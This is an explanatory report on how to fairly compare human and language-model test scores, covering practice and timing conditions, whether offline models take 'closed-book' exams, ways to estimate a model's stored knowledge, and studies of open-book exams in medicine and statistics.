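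People find nested sentences harder with each added layer, and linguists explain this as a limit on performance in people who know the grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models offer no good explanation of this pattern, and treats it as evidence against regarding models as theories of human language. On that view, a score from matched conditions still does little to show whether people and models share the same competence. Lampinen replies that nobody can refute a claim about perfect underlying competence, and that researchers should compare what people actually do.

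Choosing the right verb also doesn't require fully understanding the sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests comprehension with 9,720 questions about 360 nested sentences. The sentences come in pairs with the same grammar, one plausible and the other implausible. Models did worse as the nesting deepened, and tended to rely on plausibility instead of working out who did what.

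### One question per person

Lampinen gave the model a substitute for the students' practice. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) instead took practice away from people. Two of them had found earlier that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones, and took this as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do. But they had only assumed how people would behave.

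The underlying task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One question pairs a sentence explaining that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe with a sentence calling a female rabbit a buck. The second doesn't follow from the first, so the correct answer is no. Under the misleading instruction, which is to judge whether the sentences have many words in common, the correct answer is yes, so we can tell from the answer which task the test-taker is doing.

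Webson and colleagues wanted the human test to be "as zero-shot as possible". They recruited 597 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them a single test question, with no practice and no feedback. They asked four control questions afterwards, so that these couldn't provide hints. They excluded 93 people who had finished too quickly, leaving 504.

People generally followed misleading instructions, while most of the models tended to do the underlying task instead. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not consistently. For example, when the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, all of the people's answers fitted that question, while all of GPT-4's fitted the underlying task. People and models behaved more alike when the instruction was irrelevant. With a remark about Middle English grammar inserted between the sentences, people still got the underlying task right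 79% of the time, and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. The researchers had earlier treated doing the task despite an irrelevant instruction as a weakness in models, but people did the same.

A small pilot shows why practice would have spoiled this experiment. Undergraduates answered 32 questions each, and some learned after every answer whether it was right for the underlying task. One student, whose instruction asked about paraphrases, noticed that the feedback didn't match the instruction and switched to judging whether one sentence followed from the other. After a few rounds of feedback, the student's answers no longer showed how people respond to the instruction alone.

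### Choosing between the two remedies

Webson and colleagues admit that their zero-shot condition is "perhaps even contrived". Outside the laboratory, people given an instruction can usually try the task, see what happens and ask questions, and most psychology experiments begin with a few practice items. Webson and colleagues agree with Lampinen that a few-shot test is probably better for studying what a model can do, but they think zero-shot results still matter because many studies have found models insensitive to instructions.

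Testing people without practice makes sense when a researcher wants to know how test-takers respond to an unfamiliar request, for instance whether a chatbot does what a new user literally asks. Lampinen compares zero-shot testing to shouting a question at a stranger in the street, who may well ignore it. Students taking an exam, however, have usually seen past papers and know what an answer should look like, so a model needs some examples to be in a similar position. The examples should show the format without teaching the subject, because if they taught geology, a geology exam would test how well the model learned from them.

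A later study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), used both remedies. It gave each person two practice items and then a single test sentence with one question. The 31 models saw worked examples that contained none of the difficult structures. One test sentence was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with a question about whom the student liked. On sentences like this, people were right 32.3% of the time and GPT-5 98%. The gap was much smaller on sentences that lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where people averaged 25.8% and GPT-5 46.8%.

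These conditions are better matched than those in the first nested-sentence experiments, but they still put people at a disadvantage. The words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, so people couldn't reread the sentence, and any answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. The model had the whole sentence in its prompt. The low human scores reflect one quick reading, and people would probably do better with the sentence on paper.

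### Four ways of looking at a picture

It is hard to judge how much such details matter when studies differ in many ways at once. Kang and colleagues changed only the viewing conditions in their November 2026 picture experiment. They collected 35,136 answers to 960 questions from 153 people. Some people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds, generally too short a time to move their eyes, while others looked as long as they liked. The question appeared either both before and after the picture or only after it. The table covers the two-option questions, where chance is 50%.

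| Time with the picture | Question comes | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | only after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | only after the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | before and after | 81.0% |

People scored 14 points higher in the best condition than in the worst. Knowing the question in advance added only 1.8 points when they had a brief glimpse of the picture, but 5.2 when they had time to search it. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people in the hardest condition but only 6 did in the easiest. Seven models are therefore "above human level" or not depending on how the experimenter showed people the pictures. The choice of condition matters most when human and model scores are close. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

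Most benchmark reports don't give enough detail for readers to check for this problem. Of the 101 reports Kang and colleagues audited, only one mentioned a time limit for its human test-takers and only one gave the screen resolution. The original tests may have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the published descriptions. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. People in the new experiment scored at most 60.6%, even when they had only two options to choose from.

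Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and keeping the picture on screen, because this is closest to how models take the test and people agreed with each other most in this condition. This setup is still a poor match for V\*, because participants couldn't zoom in and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues advise either allowing zooming on such benchmarks or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

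These results concern pictures, so they apply to written exams only by analogy. Written exam questions don't disappear after 80 milliseconds, and we can't use the 14-point difference to estimate how much a written exam's conditions would change scores. But written tests also have conditions that can vary, such as whether people may reread a passage and whether they know the question before they start reading. Changing these conditions could also shift human scores, and a report that leaves them out has the same gap as the reports in the audit.

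### Conditions that only one side can have

Matching is harder when a condition makes sense only for people. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) gave models almost the same instructions as people on tests of irony, metaphor and hints. The human instructions ended by asking for an answer "as quickly as possible". For the models, the researchers replaced this with a list of the permitted answers, because the models only assigned a probability to each answer number and could not hurry.

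The reasoning that newer models write out seems equivalent to thinking time, but there is no agreed way to match an amount of reasoning to a person's five seconds. In the study by Amouyal and colleagues, more reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 55 points on sentences like the one about the hunter and the deer. A researcher can give both people and models plenty of time, or report the model's score at several reasoning settings.

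Researchers can't make a model tired, but they can keep people from getting tired by giving each person very few questions, as Webson's and Amouyal's teams did. Asking a model to imitate a human limit doesn't seem to work. Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer after, say, an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between viewing conditions, compared with 14 for people.

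Schooling and experience are the hardest to match. The Milan researchers tried in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. Their own model, of an older type than GPT-2, had learned from 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. They argued that this was enough language to learn from, since a child hears fewer than 30 million words in its first three years. Models now learn from far more text. Webson and colleagues put the training text of Google's T5 at a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is tens of thousands of times what the child hears.

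Whether this is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could learn nested grammar from a human amount of language. Researchers asking whether children need inborn grammatical knowledge need to settle that first. A publisher choosing between a model and a proofreader doesn't, because the model is already trained. The publisher should also keep fatigue in the comparison, because the mistakes a proofreader makes when tired end up in print too.

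A researcher therefore has to state the question before anyone can say whether the conditions match:

| Question | Conditions for people | Conditions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can they do the task once they know what it involves? | Instructions, practice, enough time | Worked examples, room to reason |
| How do they respond to an unfamiliar request? | One question, no practice or feedback | The same words, zero-shot |
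| Does grammar require inborn knowledge? | An ordinary childhood | A similar amount of language |
| Who would do a job better? | A normal working day with the usual tools | The product as the employer would use it |

Stating the question keeps researchers from treating every difference as a flaw, though they can still disagree about how many examples are equivalent to 40 practice sentences. If a biosecurity researcher asks what a model knows that an untrained person doesn't, giving the person a virology course before the test would defeat the purpose of the comparison. The researcher should still make sure that the person understands the answer format and has time to read the questions.

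## Is a model without internet access taking a closed-book exam?

Besides setting the instructions, practice and time limit, a tester must decide what the test-takers may consult. This is simple with people, because an invigilator can remove their books and notes. A language model with its search tool switched off can't look anything up either, but its developers trained it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that still counts as a closed-book exam, the people in the human baseline should work without notes; otherwise, it could be fair to let them use a textbook, or even the internet.

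### Three answers

Most researchers say that a model without internet access is taking a closed-book exam. It can't look anything up, so it relies on what is already in its weights, which don't change during the test. It also has some of the same problems as a student without notes. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that training doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact. The model also can't show which document an answer came from, as systems that search usually can. On this view, training counts as studying, and no exam forbids a student from studying an enormous amount.

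The argument for calling the exam "open-book" starts from how much a model has learned in training. Examiners take books away to find out what candidates have learned, and they assume that nobody has learned the whole library. In 2020, the largest version of Google's T5 already scored 42.8% on WebQuestions without looking anything up, while the best system that looked up its answers scored 42.4%. Systems that looked up answers still did better on two other sets of questions. If one test-taker does about as well without books as another does with them, taking the books away achieves little, and a person with a reference library might be a fairer comparison.

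"Semi-open-book" is a compromise between "closed-book" and "open-book". A model can draw on a large body of material, but that material is fixed when training ends, incomplete, increasingly out of date and wrong in places. The model resembles a test-taker who brings a folder of old notes, some of them copied incorrectly.

A student's memory is also fixed by the time the exam starts, and it can be just as partial, dated and wrong. These properties therefore can't show that a model isn't taking a closed-book exam, even if it learned the material in an unusual way.

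Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the rules of the exam from the information the test-taker already has. A model with no search and no supplied text is working under closed-book rules. How much of the relevant material it has stored has to be measured, and the result can differ between an exam on American history and one on last month's earthquakes.

The label "closed-book" also needs checking, since some researchers apply it to questions instead of test-takers. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024) classifies 370 of 834 questions about textbook chapters as "closed-book" because a reader can understand them without seeing the chapter. A model may still have the chapter in its prompt when it answers them.

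### One page of notes

"Semi-open-book" has no settled definition. A workable one is that the test-taker can't look up new material during the test but has a limited amount fixed beforehand. That could describe a model answering from its weights alone or one with a small collection of documents stored offline. The distinction matters because a tester can rerun the test without the documents but not without the weights.

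Universities similarly let students bring one page of notes to some exams, and they don't agree on a name for this either. The University of Hawaii's *Limited Open-Book Final Exam* (2020), a law exam, allowed one printed page. A computing course allows one handwritten page but calls its exams "closed book with note sheet", according to Dickinson College's *Exams* (2026). Under a guide from the American University of Sharjah, both would probably count as "restricted" open-book exams.

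van Mil, Shermer and Thomson (2024), in *Use of a One-Page Reference Guide in On-Campus Timed Exams*, describe how two British chemistry departments introduced such a page after the pandemic. Strathclyde allowed one handwritten side of A4, and Bath allowed both sides with no restriction on the text. The departments kept the notes short partly to win over their staff, and partly because students in fully open-book exams had tended to read their notes too much and revise too little. Nobody inspected the pages. Of the 287 students who answered a survey, at least 95% felt that the page had improved their preparation, although only about a quarter of the students had replied.

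A model's weights differ from a student's page of notes in several ways. The student chooses what to write down, knows what is on the page and can copy a formula from it exactly, whereas nobody chooses fact by fact what a model stores, and the model can't read its weights back. The student also has her memory as well as the page, while the weights have to serve as both. And a page holds perhaps a few hundred words, far fewer than a model is trained on.

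A small offline collection is closer to the page of notes. The model can read its text word for word, and the tester can say exactly what is in it. The main difference is that students prepare their own page. Writing it is a form of revision, so it already helps them before the exam starts, whereas a model gets nothing from a collection until it reads it. The model also has to find the right passage among documents that it didn't select. Students with a whole textbook can have the same problem. The University of Edinburgh's *Open book examinations* warns that those who haven't studied may be unable to find the relevant section.

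Researchers usually call a test open-book if the model can consult a collection of documents, even a fixed one. *FanOutQA* (2024), a set of questions that each require facts from many documents, lets models search a copy of Wikipedia from a fixed date in its open-book setting. In another setting, it gives them the text of the articles they need. The term "semi-open-book" is useful here only as a reminder that the model couldn't reach the live internet. It doesn't specify whether the collection was an encyclopedia or three pages, so a report should name the documents and their date.

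### Testing a model before and after it reads the textbook

Ciosici and colleagues offer the clearest scheme for keeping these conditions apart, in a task they called Learning from Textbooks (LEFT). They rewrote the review questions from two free college textbooks, *American Government 2e* and *U.S. History*, as pairs of true and false statements. For example, a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed could become a true statement with the date August 2, 1776, and a false one with the date August 2, 1746. The two statements share nearly all their words, so a model can't do well just by checking whether a statement sounds like the book.

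A model takes the test in three conditions. Before reading the textbook, it has only its general training, like a person who sits the exam before taking the class. In the closed-book condition after reading, the researchers may train it on the textbook by any method that doesn't keep a copy of the text. In the open-book condition, it gets a paragraph from the textbook with each statement. The table shows the results of a T5 model with three billion parameters on 214 statements about American government.

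| Condition | What T5 had | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | General training only | 106 | 49.5% |
| Closed-book, after reading | Further training on the chapters | 112 | 52.3% |
| Open-book, automatic retrieval | A paragraph picked by a search program | 131 | 61.2% |
| Open-book, right paragraph | The relevant paragraph, picked by hand | 159 | 74.3% |

T5 started at about the 50% expected from guessing, so it had no usable knowledge of the material. After reading the chapters, it got six more statements right, a gain well within the margin of error of about seven points either way. Poor retrieval accounts for the 13-point gap between the two open-book rows. Even when given the right paragraph, T5 got a quarter of the statements wrong, so some of its mistakes came from poor reading rather than missing knowledge.

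Training on the textbook may also have made T5 worse at answering questions. When Ciosici and colleagues gave the right paragraph to the version of T5 trained on the chapters, it scored 63.1%, eleven points below the version that wasn't. The small gain from training on the textbook therefore reflects a poor training method at least as much as any general limit on what models can learn from a book.

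These scores date from 2021. A current model would almost certainly do far better than chance before reading, since the web covers introductory American government widely. No people took the test, so we don't know what someone who hasn't taken the class would score, and the comparison with such a person is only an analogy. The scheme is still more useful than the scores because it separates what a model had already stored, what it can learn by reading, and what it can do with the text in its prompt.

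### How much of its training text a model can use

For most models, nobody outside the company that made them can check whether an answer was in the training data. *NanoKnow* avoids this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question, the researchers searched the collection for the 100 most promising documents, looked for the answer in them, and had another model check that the passage containing it answered the question. The collection held answers to 66% of a set of questions people had typed into Google and 71% of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

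If training made a model an open-book candidate, nanochat should have been able to answer most of those questions. The results below are for its official 1.9-billion-parameter version. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the expected wording.

| Was the answer in the training text? | Supplied with the question | Google questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 0.8% | 1.5% |
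| Yes | Nothing | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Yes | A passage from the training text | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Yes | The passage the question was written from | – | 67.2% |
| No | The passage the question was written from | – | 55.4% |

The model answered about 13% of all the Google questions from memory, although its training text contained answers to 66%. Its score more than doubled when it was shown a passage it had already trained on. An open book would have made that passage available all along, so these results are strong evidence against calling the model an open-book candidate. Its stored knowledge was more like the memory of a student who once read the book quickly. Larger versions of nanochat were more than twice as likely to recall an answer that appeared in over 50 documents as one that appeared in five or fewer.

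Stored knowledge still seemed to help a little when the passage was supplied. The model scored higher on SQuAD questions whose answers had been in its training text, by 12 points when graded on exact wording and by about 5 when another model graded the answers more leniently. Some of that gap may exist because facts missing from 97 million documents are probably more obscure.

Nanochat is tiny by current standards, and the largest models store much more. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare facts in web pages that developers normally filter out as low-quality. They chose facts on which two sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and asked 32 models 1,094 questions about them, without search. The best models gave one or both accounts and no wrong answer on about 98% of the questions. Within one family of models,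 the share of questions on which a model failed completely fell from 81% for the smallest to 8.5% for the largest.

The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on only 52% of the questions. Pan and colleagues interpret this as models remembering one version of a fact and losing the other, and models did recall both versions more often when the rarer one had appeared in more documents. But a model that gives only 26 August may have stored the other date and rejected it as a mistake. Pan and colleagues found cases where a model settled on a consensus while reasoning and dropped an account that it gave with reasoning off. The 52% may therefore understate how much these models have stored, which makes it weaker evidence of their knowledge than the 98%.

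### Facts from the last ninety days

A model without internet access can't look up events that happened after its training data ends, so testers can use questions about recent events to find the limits of its knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tested models on an older benchmark, BrowseComp, whose questions were meant to require long web searches. With every tool removed, models still answered between about 20% and 44% of the questions, so the benchmark was partly measuring memory. Each model had four tries, and a question counted as answered if any try was right, so scores would have been lower with a single try.

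They then had people write 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depended on a fact from the previous 90 days. They took the facts from databases of films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes, software flaws and news, and left out anything widely reported. Reviewers checked that no older page could replace the recent one. They also dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

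A drop like that could also mean that the new questions were harder. To check, the researchers had another group of people attempt both sets using only web search, and required them to try for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Models with search scored 51% to 77% on the old questions but only 28% to 43% on the new ones, so stored knowledge had been helping them even when they could look things up.

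The result below 2% follows largely from how the questions were built, so it isn't evidence that models know little. It does show that a model's stored knowledge ends at a certain date, and that the same model can have stored a good part of the answers to one exam and almost none of the answers to another. Contamination explains only part of the gap between the old and new questions, because a model can also piece together an answer from general knowledge without having seen the question.

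An offline collection can even make a model do worse. In another experiment, the researchers gave six models a searchable library without any of the documents that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a library. More than half of their searches started from their own guesses, and when the library didn't confirm a guess, they often switched to a wrong answer. *NanoKnow* reports a smaller drop, in which one irrelevant passage lowered a small model's accuracy on the Google questions from 22.6% to 19.4%. Anyone who uses a small collection therefore needs to check that it covers the exam.

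### Recall depends on how the tester asks

A single closed-book run can miss facts that a model has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) put simple factual questions to models whose written reasoning can be switched on and off. On one set of 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% correctly when it replied at once and about 28% when it reasoned first. The gain is surprising because most of the questions need no working out, and a person either remembers a fact like the year of an award or doesn't.

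Some of the gain seems to come simply from producing more text before the answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning also helps. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers switched reasoning off and supplied the list with the answer removed, the model again gave the right name.

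Students also write out lists in the margin to jog their memory, and this doesn't count as consulting notes. Reasoning therefore leaves the exam closed-book, but it changes how much of the model's stored knowledge the test detects. It can also mislead. On those 1,000 questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was invented. Part of the difference probably arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared repeated answers to the same question.

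Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to build models with as little stored knowledge as possible. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. For each model, they also trained an ordinary one of the same design on the same text with the names left in. On one set of facts, the placeholder model trained on the most text scored 3.7% from memory, while its ordinary counterpart scored 33.8%. When given the relevant text, the placeholder model scored 45.6% and the ordinary one 38.9%.

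These models seem well suited to a closed-book exam because they can read but appear to have little stored knowledge. Their low scores from memory are partly a result of the test design, since the researchers also put placeholders into the questions, and nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without a text about that person. The scores with text supplied are more informative, because they show that a model can lose nearly all its recall of names and still read well. The models had at most three billion parameters, and the researchers trained each of them further on the tests, so it is uncertain whether the same would hold for leading models. No company offers a leading model of this kind, so a tester who wants to rule out stored knowledge has to change the exam instead.

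### Placing a model for a given exam

Three runs are enough to estimate how much of the book a model brings to a particular exam.

The first is the exam with no materials. The tester switches off search and any other tools, supplies no reference text, and leaves reasoning on if the model will have it in the comparison with people. The number of tries also matters, since a score that counts the best of four will look much higher than a score from one. Checking the settings is a safer way to confirm that tools are off than reading what the model writes, because Gemini's reasoning often included plans to search the web even though Gekhman and colleagues had disabled search.

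Marking can also distort the score from this run. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that an automatic marker had rejected and found 40 acceptable, either because T5 had phrased the answer differently or because the answer key left out a correct alternative. Another 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a particular article. After correcting for both, they estimated T5's score at about 58% instead of 36%.

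The second run is a control that tests facts the model can't have stored. The facts have to be new, not just the questions, because a model that has never seen a question may still have stored the answer, for example that dolomite fizzes only as a powder. The facts can come from the last few weeks, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, or the tester can invent them. For the geology exam, the tester might invent a set of minerals, with names and reactions, and ask about them in questions of the same form. A model with no materials should score near chance on these. If it does much better, it can probably infer the answers from the options, and the real exam may have the same fault.

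In the third run, the model takes the original exam with the right passage supplied for each question. This shows how well it can do when it has the knowledge it needs. The model should get the passage itself rather than a search tool, because a search tool would add retrieval failures to the score, and these lowered T5's score on the government statements by 13 points.

A simple fraction puts the three scores together:

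share = (N − C) / (S − C),

where N is the score with no materials, C the score on the control and S the score with the source supplied. A share near 0 means that the model brought almost nothing it could use, and a share near 1 means that supplying the book would hardly help. People can take the same three runs. With invented results for the geology exam, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Language model | Untrained bookkeeper |
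|---|---|---|
| Exam, no materials (N) | 70% | 30% |
| Imaginary minerals, no materials (C) | 27% | 27% |
| Exam, right passage supplied (S) | 90% | 85% |
| Share | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The model and the bookkeeper both took a closed-book exam, but the model already knew about two-thirds of what it could have gained from the book, while the bookkeeper knew almost none of it. If any result can be called "semi-open-book" in the sense of stored knowledge, it is one in this middle range. A student who had just finished the course might well get a share like the model's, which is another reason not to treat the number as specific to machines.

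The share is a rough estimate. With 40 questions, each score could be off by about 14 points, and the share becomes meaningless if S is close to C. It also depends on which passages the tester supplies. For nanochat on SQuAD, the share is 0.22 if S comes from passages in the model's training text and 0.15 if S comes from the passages the questions were written from. People should try the control questions too, with the passages supplied, to check that they are about as hard as the real ones.

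The share can help a tester choose the human baseline. If it is close to 0, an untrained person without notes starts with about the same relevant knowledge as the model. If it is high, a comparison with that person mostly measures a difference in training, which may be what a biosecurity researcher wants. A researcher who wants to compare how well people and models reason about geology should give the passages to both.

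## How access to reference material changes scores

A test-taker who gets the right passage with each question only has to read it. In a real open-book exam, people have to work out what they need to know and find it themselves, usually with a time limit. In studies of students and doctors, the effect of open-book access on scores ranged from no change to gains of about 15 percentage points.

### A medical exam before and during the pandemic

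Second-year medical students at Imperial College London took their end-of-year exam without notes in 2019. In 2020, because of the pandemic, the next cohort took theirs at home and could use the internet, journals and their lecture notes. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared the 320 students of 2019 with the 337 of 2020. Both exams had 128 five-option multiple-choice questions, with about a minute for each.

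The average score rose from 72.1% to 85.7%. Two of the researchers had sorted the questions into those that required only recalling a fact and those that required understanding a concept or applying it to a new case. They expected the internet to help mainly with recall.

| Type of question | Closed-book, 2019 | Open internet, 2020 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 |
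| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 |

Davies and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two gains when they measured them in odds, which account for how little room a score near 100% has to rise. The odds of a right answer rose about 2.9-fold on recall questions and 2.3-fold on the rest. But their calculation treated every student's answer as separate evidence, and only 16 questions appeared in both years. The choice of questions alone could move the 1.7-point difference by about eight points in either direction. This exam is therefore weak evidence that scores rise more on recall questions, but much stronger evidence that they rise on application questions too.

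One likely reason is that students often fail an application question because they lack a fact. A student who understands how the body regulates salt but has forgotten the name of a hormone can look it up and then reason as usual.

Other things besides access to reference material changed between the two years. The 2020 students were a different year group, answered mostly new questions, and had six weeks' notice of the new format. Nobody supervised them, so some may have conferred, although each saw the questions in a different order. The pass mark was the same in both years, and examiners had set it for 2020 before they knew that the exam would be open-book, which suggests that the two exams were about equally hard. The 16 repeated questions would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but Davies and colleagues don't report separate results for them. The school's final-year exam also went from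 closed-book to open-book, and its median mark stayed the same.

### Reading, revising and running out of time

Laboratory experiments can remove most of these confounds. In *Examining the Testing Effect with Open- and Closed-Book Tests*, Agarwal, Karpicke and colleagues (2007) had 36 people at Washington University in St. Louis read passages of about 1,000 words on subjects such as falcons and the Voyager spacecraft, and answer seven short questions on each. Everyone took some tests with the passage in front of them and others without it, averaging 82% with the passage and 70% without. In a second experiment, 48 people averaged 82% with the passage and 66% without.

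In one open-book condition, people received the questions together with a passage they had never read. They scored 82% and 83% in the two experiments, as high as when they had read the passage beforehand (81% both times). They scored only 18% and 16% on passages they never saw. With a text this short and easy, having it during the test made up entirely for not having studied it.

The advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone answered the same questions without the passages. People scored 65% and 66% if their earlier test had been open-book, 68% and 66% if it had been closed-book and they had then checked it against the passage, and 59% and 55% if it had been closed-book without checking. An open-book score is therefore a poor guide to what a person could answer later without the book. *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2023), a review of such research,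 found mixed effects on learning overall, but slower forgetting after closed-book tests. In a field experiment, *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, students who had practised with closed-book tests got 61% on related questions in the final exam, compared with 48% for those who had practised with open-book tests.

The people in St. Louis didn't know which kind of test was coming, but students usually do. In *Assessing Medical Student Perceptions of Open-Book Exams for Self-Directed Learning*, 71% of the 129 medical students surveyed said they spend less time studying for an open-book exam. This difference in preparation may explain why classroom studies disagree. Durning, Dong and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (2016) and found that scores tended to be higher in closed-book exams, particularly when students had prepared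 more for them.

A later review, *STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It pooled eight studies, including the Imperial exam, and open-book scores were 5.9 points higher on average. Three of the eight studies found no significant difference, and the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular exam.

How much of this applies to a human baseline depends on who took the test. Crowd workers who take a test on the day they hear about it haven't revised for it, so a book can only affect how they do during the test itself, as in St. Louis. Students who sit a real exam may have revised less because they expected to have their notes. A model can't adjust its preparation in this way, because its training ended before anyone decided whether to give it notes.

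Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to take a certification exam with or without UpToDate, an online medical reference. Those with UpToDate spent 110 seconds on each question, compared with 79 seconds for those without it. In *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification*, a study of 546 physicians, those who could use references scored higher (534 against 473 on the exam's own scale) after adjustment for their results in an earlier exam. But they were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

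Even experienced examiners can misjudge how much reference material helps. In *Randomised controlled trial of students access to resources in an examination* (2021), medical students answered multiple-choice questions both with and without resources. A panel expected the resources to help, so it set the pass mark at 59% with them and 47% without. The students scored the same in both conditions, apparently because looking things up slowed them down, so 71% passed the closed-book version and 34% passed the open-book one. A tester therefore can't safely estimate an open-book baseline by adding a few points to a closed-book score.

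### Choosing a statistical method with a page of notes

None of these studies included a language model. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, tested both people and models with and without notes. Each question in their test, StatQA, is about a table of data. For example, one question is whether patients' sex is related to their type of chest pain. The test-taker sees the name and type of each column, the number of rows, and whether the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then picks the relevant columns and every suitable statistical method from a list. An answer with one method missing or one too many counts as wrong, so guessing scores close to zero.

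Three of the human test-takers were postgraduates in statistics, and three in other scientific or technical subjects. After watching a tutorial video, each answered a set of questions without references, then a different set with notes. The notes filled less than a page and gave a few words on when to use each method, such as the chi-square test for categories in large samples and Fisher's exact test for small ones. The models received the same notes in their prompts. Nobody had to search the internet, so some would call this condition "semi-open-book".

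| Test-taker | Without notes | With notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates in other subjects | 18.1% | 34.5% | 16.4 |
| Postgraduates in statistics | 23.3% | 53.5% | 30.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, one worked example | 31.9% | 36.1% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, one worked example | 48.0% | 53.2% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o, one worked example | 49.4% | 64.8% | 15.5 |

Without notes, training in statistics made surprisingly little difference. The statistics postgraduates gave 27 right answers out of 116 and the others gave 21, a gap that could easily be chance. With notes, the statistics postgraduates got 62 right and the others 40. The notes seem to have helped most when people had enough training to use them.

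Postgraduates in statistics got surprisingly few of the questions right, fewer than a quarter, and the marking probably explains part of this. One question concerns a "linear relationship" between two columns of numbers. Many statisticians would choose Pearson's correlation coefficient, the standard measure of a linear relationship. The answer key requires Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients as well, so Pearson's alone scores zero. The notes list Pearson's and Spearman's on the same line, with the same description. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning which answers the key required.

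One model's result fits this explanation. LLaMA-3 8B, a small model, scored 23.6% zero-shot. After further training on questions the same program had generated from other tables, it scored 77.1% without notes, higher than any other model or either group of people. It may have learned some statistics, but it had also seen many answers that followed the key's conventions.

The human results are also uncertain because each group had only three people, so one unusually good or careless person could shift a score noticeably. Everyone worked without notes first, so part of the gain may come from practice. Reversing the order for half of them wouldn't have solved this, because people can't forget notes they have already read. The people also answered only a sample of about a tenth of the models' 1,163 questions. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to what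 models can do now.

### Eight comparisons with one model

StatQA shows how much the result of comparing GPT-4o with people depends on who had reference material. The table gives GPT-4o's lead over each human group in percentage points.

| Human group | GPT-4o zero-shot, no notes (44.2%) | GPT-4o with one example and notes (64.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, no notes (18.1%) | +26 | +47 |
| Statistics, no notes (23.3%) | +21 | +42 |
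| Other subjects, with notes (34.5%) | +10 | +30 |
| Statistics, with notes (53.5%) | −9 | +11 |

People scored higher in only one of the eight comparisons, the one in which the statistics postgraduates had notes and the model didn't. Zhu and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that models with ordinary prompts remain behind people trained in statistics, though they add that notes can reverse the result. GPT-4o leads by 11 points when both sides have notes, by 21 when neither does, and by 47 when only GPT-4o does.

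The worked example also raised GPT-4o's score without notes, from 44.2% to 49.4%, which cut the statistics postgraduates' lead from 9 points to 4. With only 116 human answers, a 4-point lead could be due to chance. The score with the example is arguably the fairer comparison, because the people had watched a tutorial.

### Different mistakes

Zhu and colleagues also compared which questions each test-taker got wrong and how. Models mostly chose the right kind of method but included some methods that didn't suit the data. One question asked whether the heights and weights of Pokémon vary to the same degree. According to the column information, neither followed a normal distribution, yet one model included two tests that require normally distributed data. When asked why, it described the variables as normally distributed.

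People more often chose the wrong kind of method. Their most common mistake was to treat a question about categories, like the one on sex and chest pain, as a question about correlation, which needs numerical data. They still made this mistake when they had the notes. The notes grouped the methods under headings, so a person who takes "relationship" to mean correlation may never look under the heading for categories.

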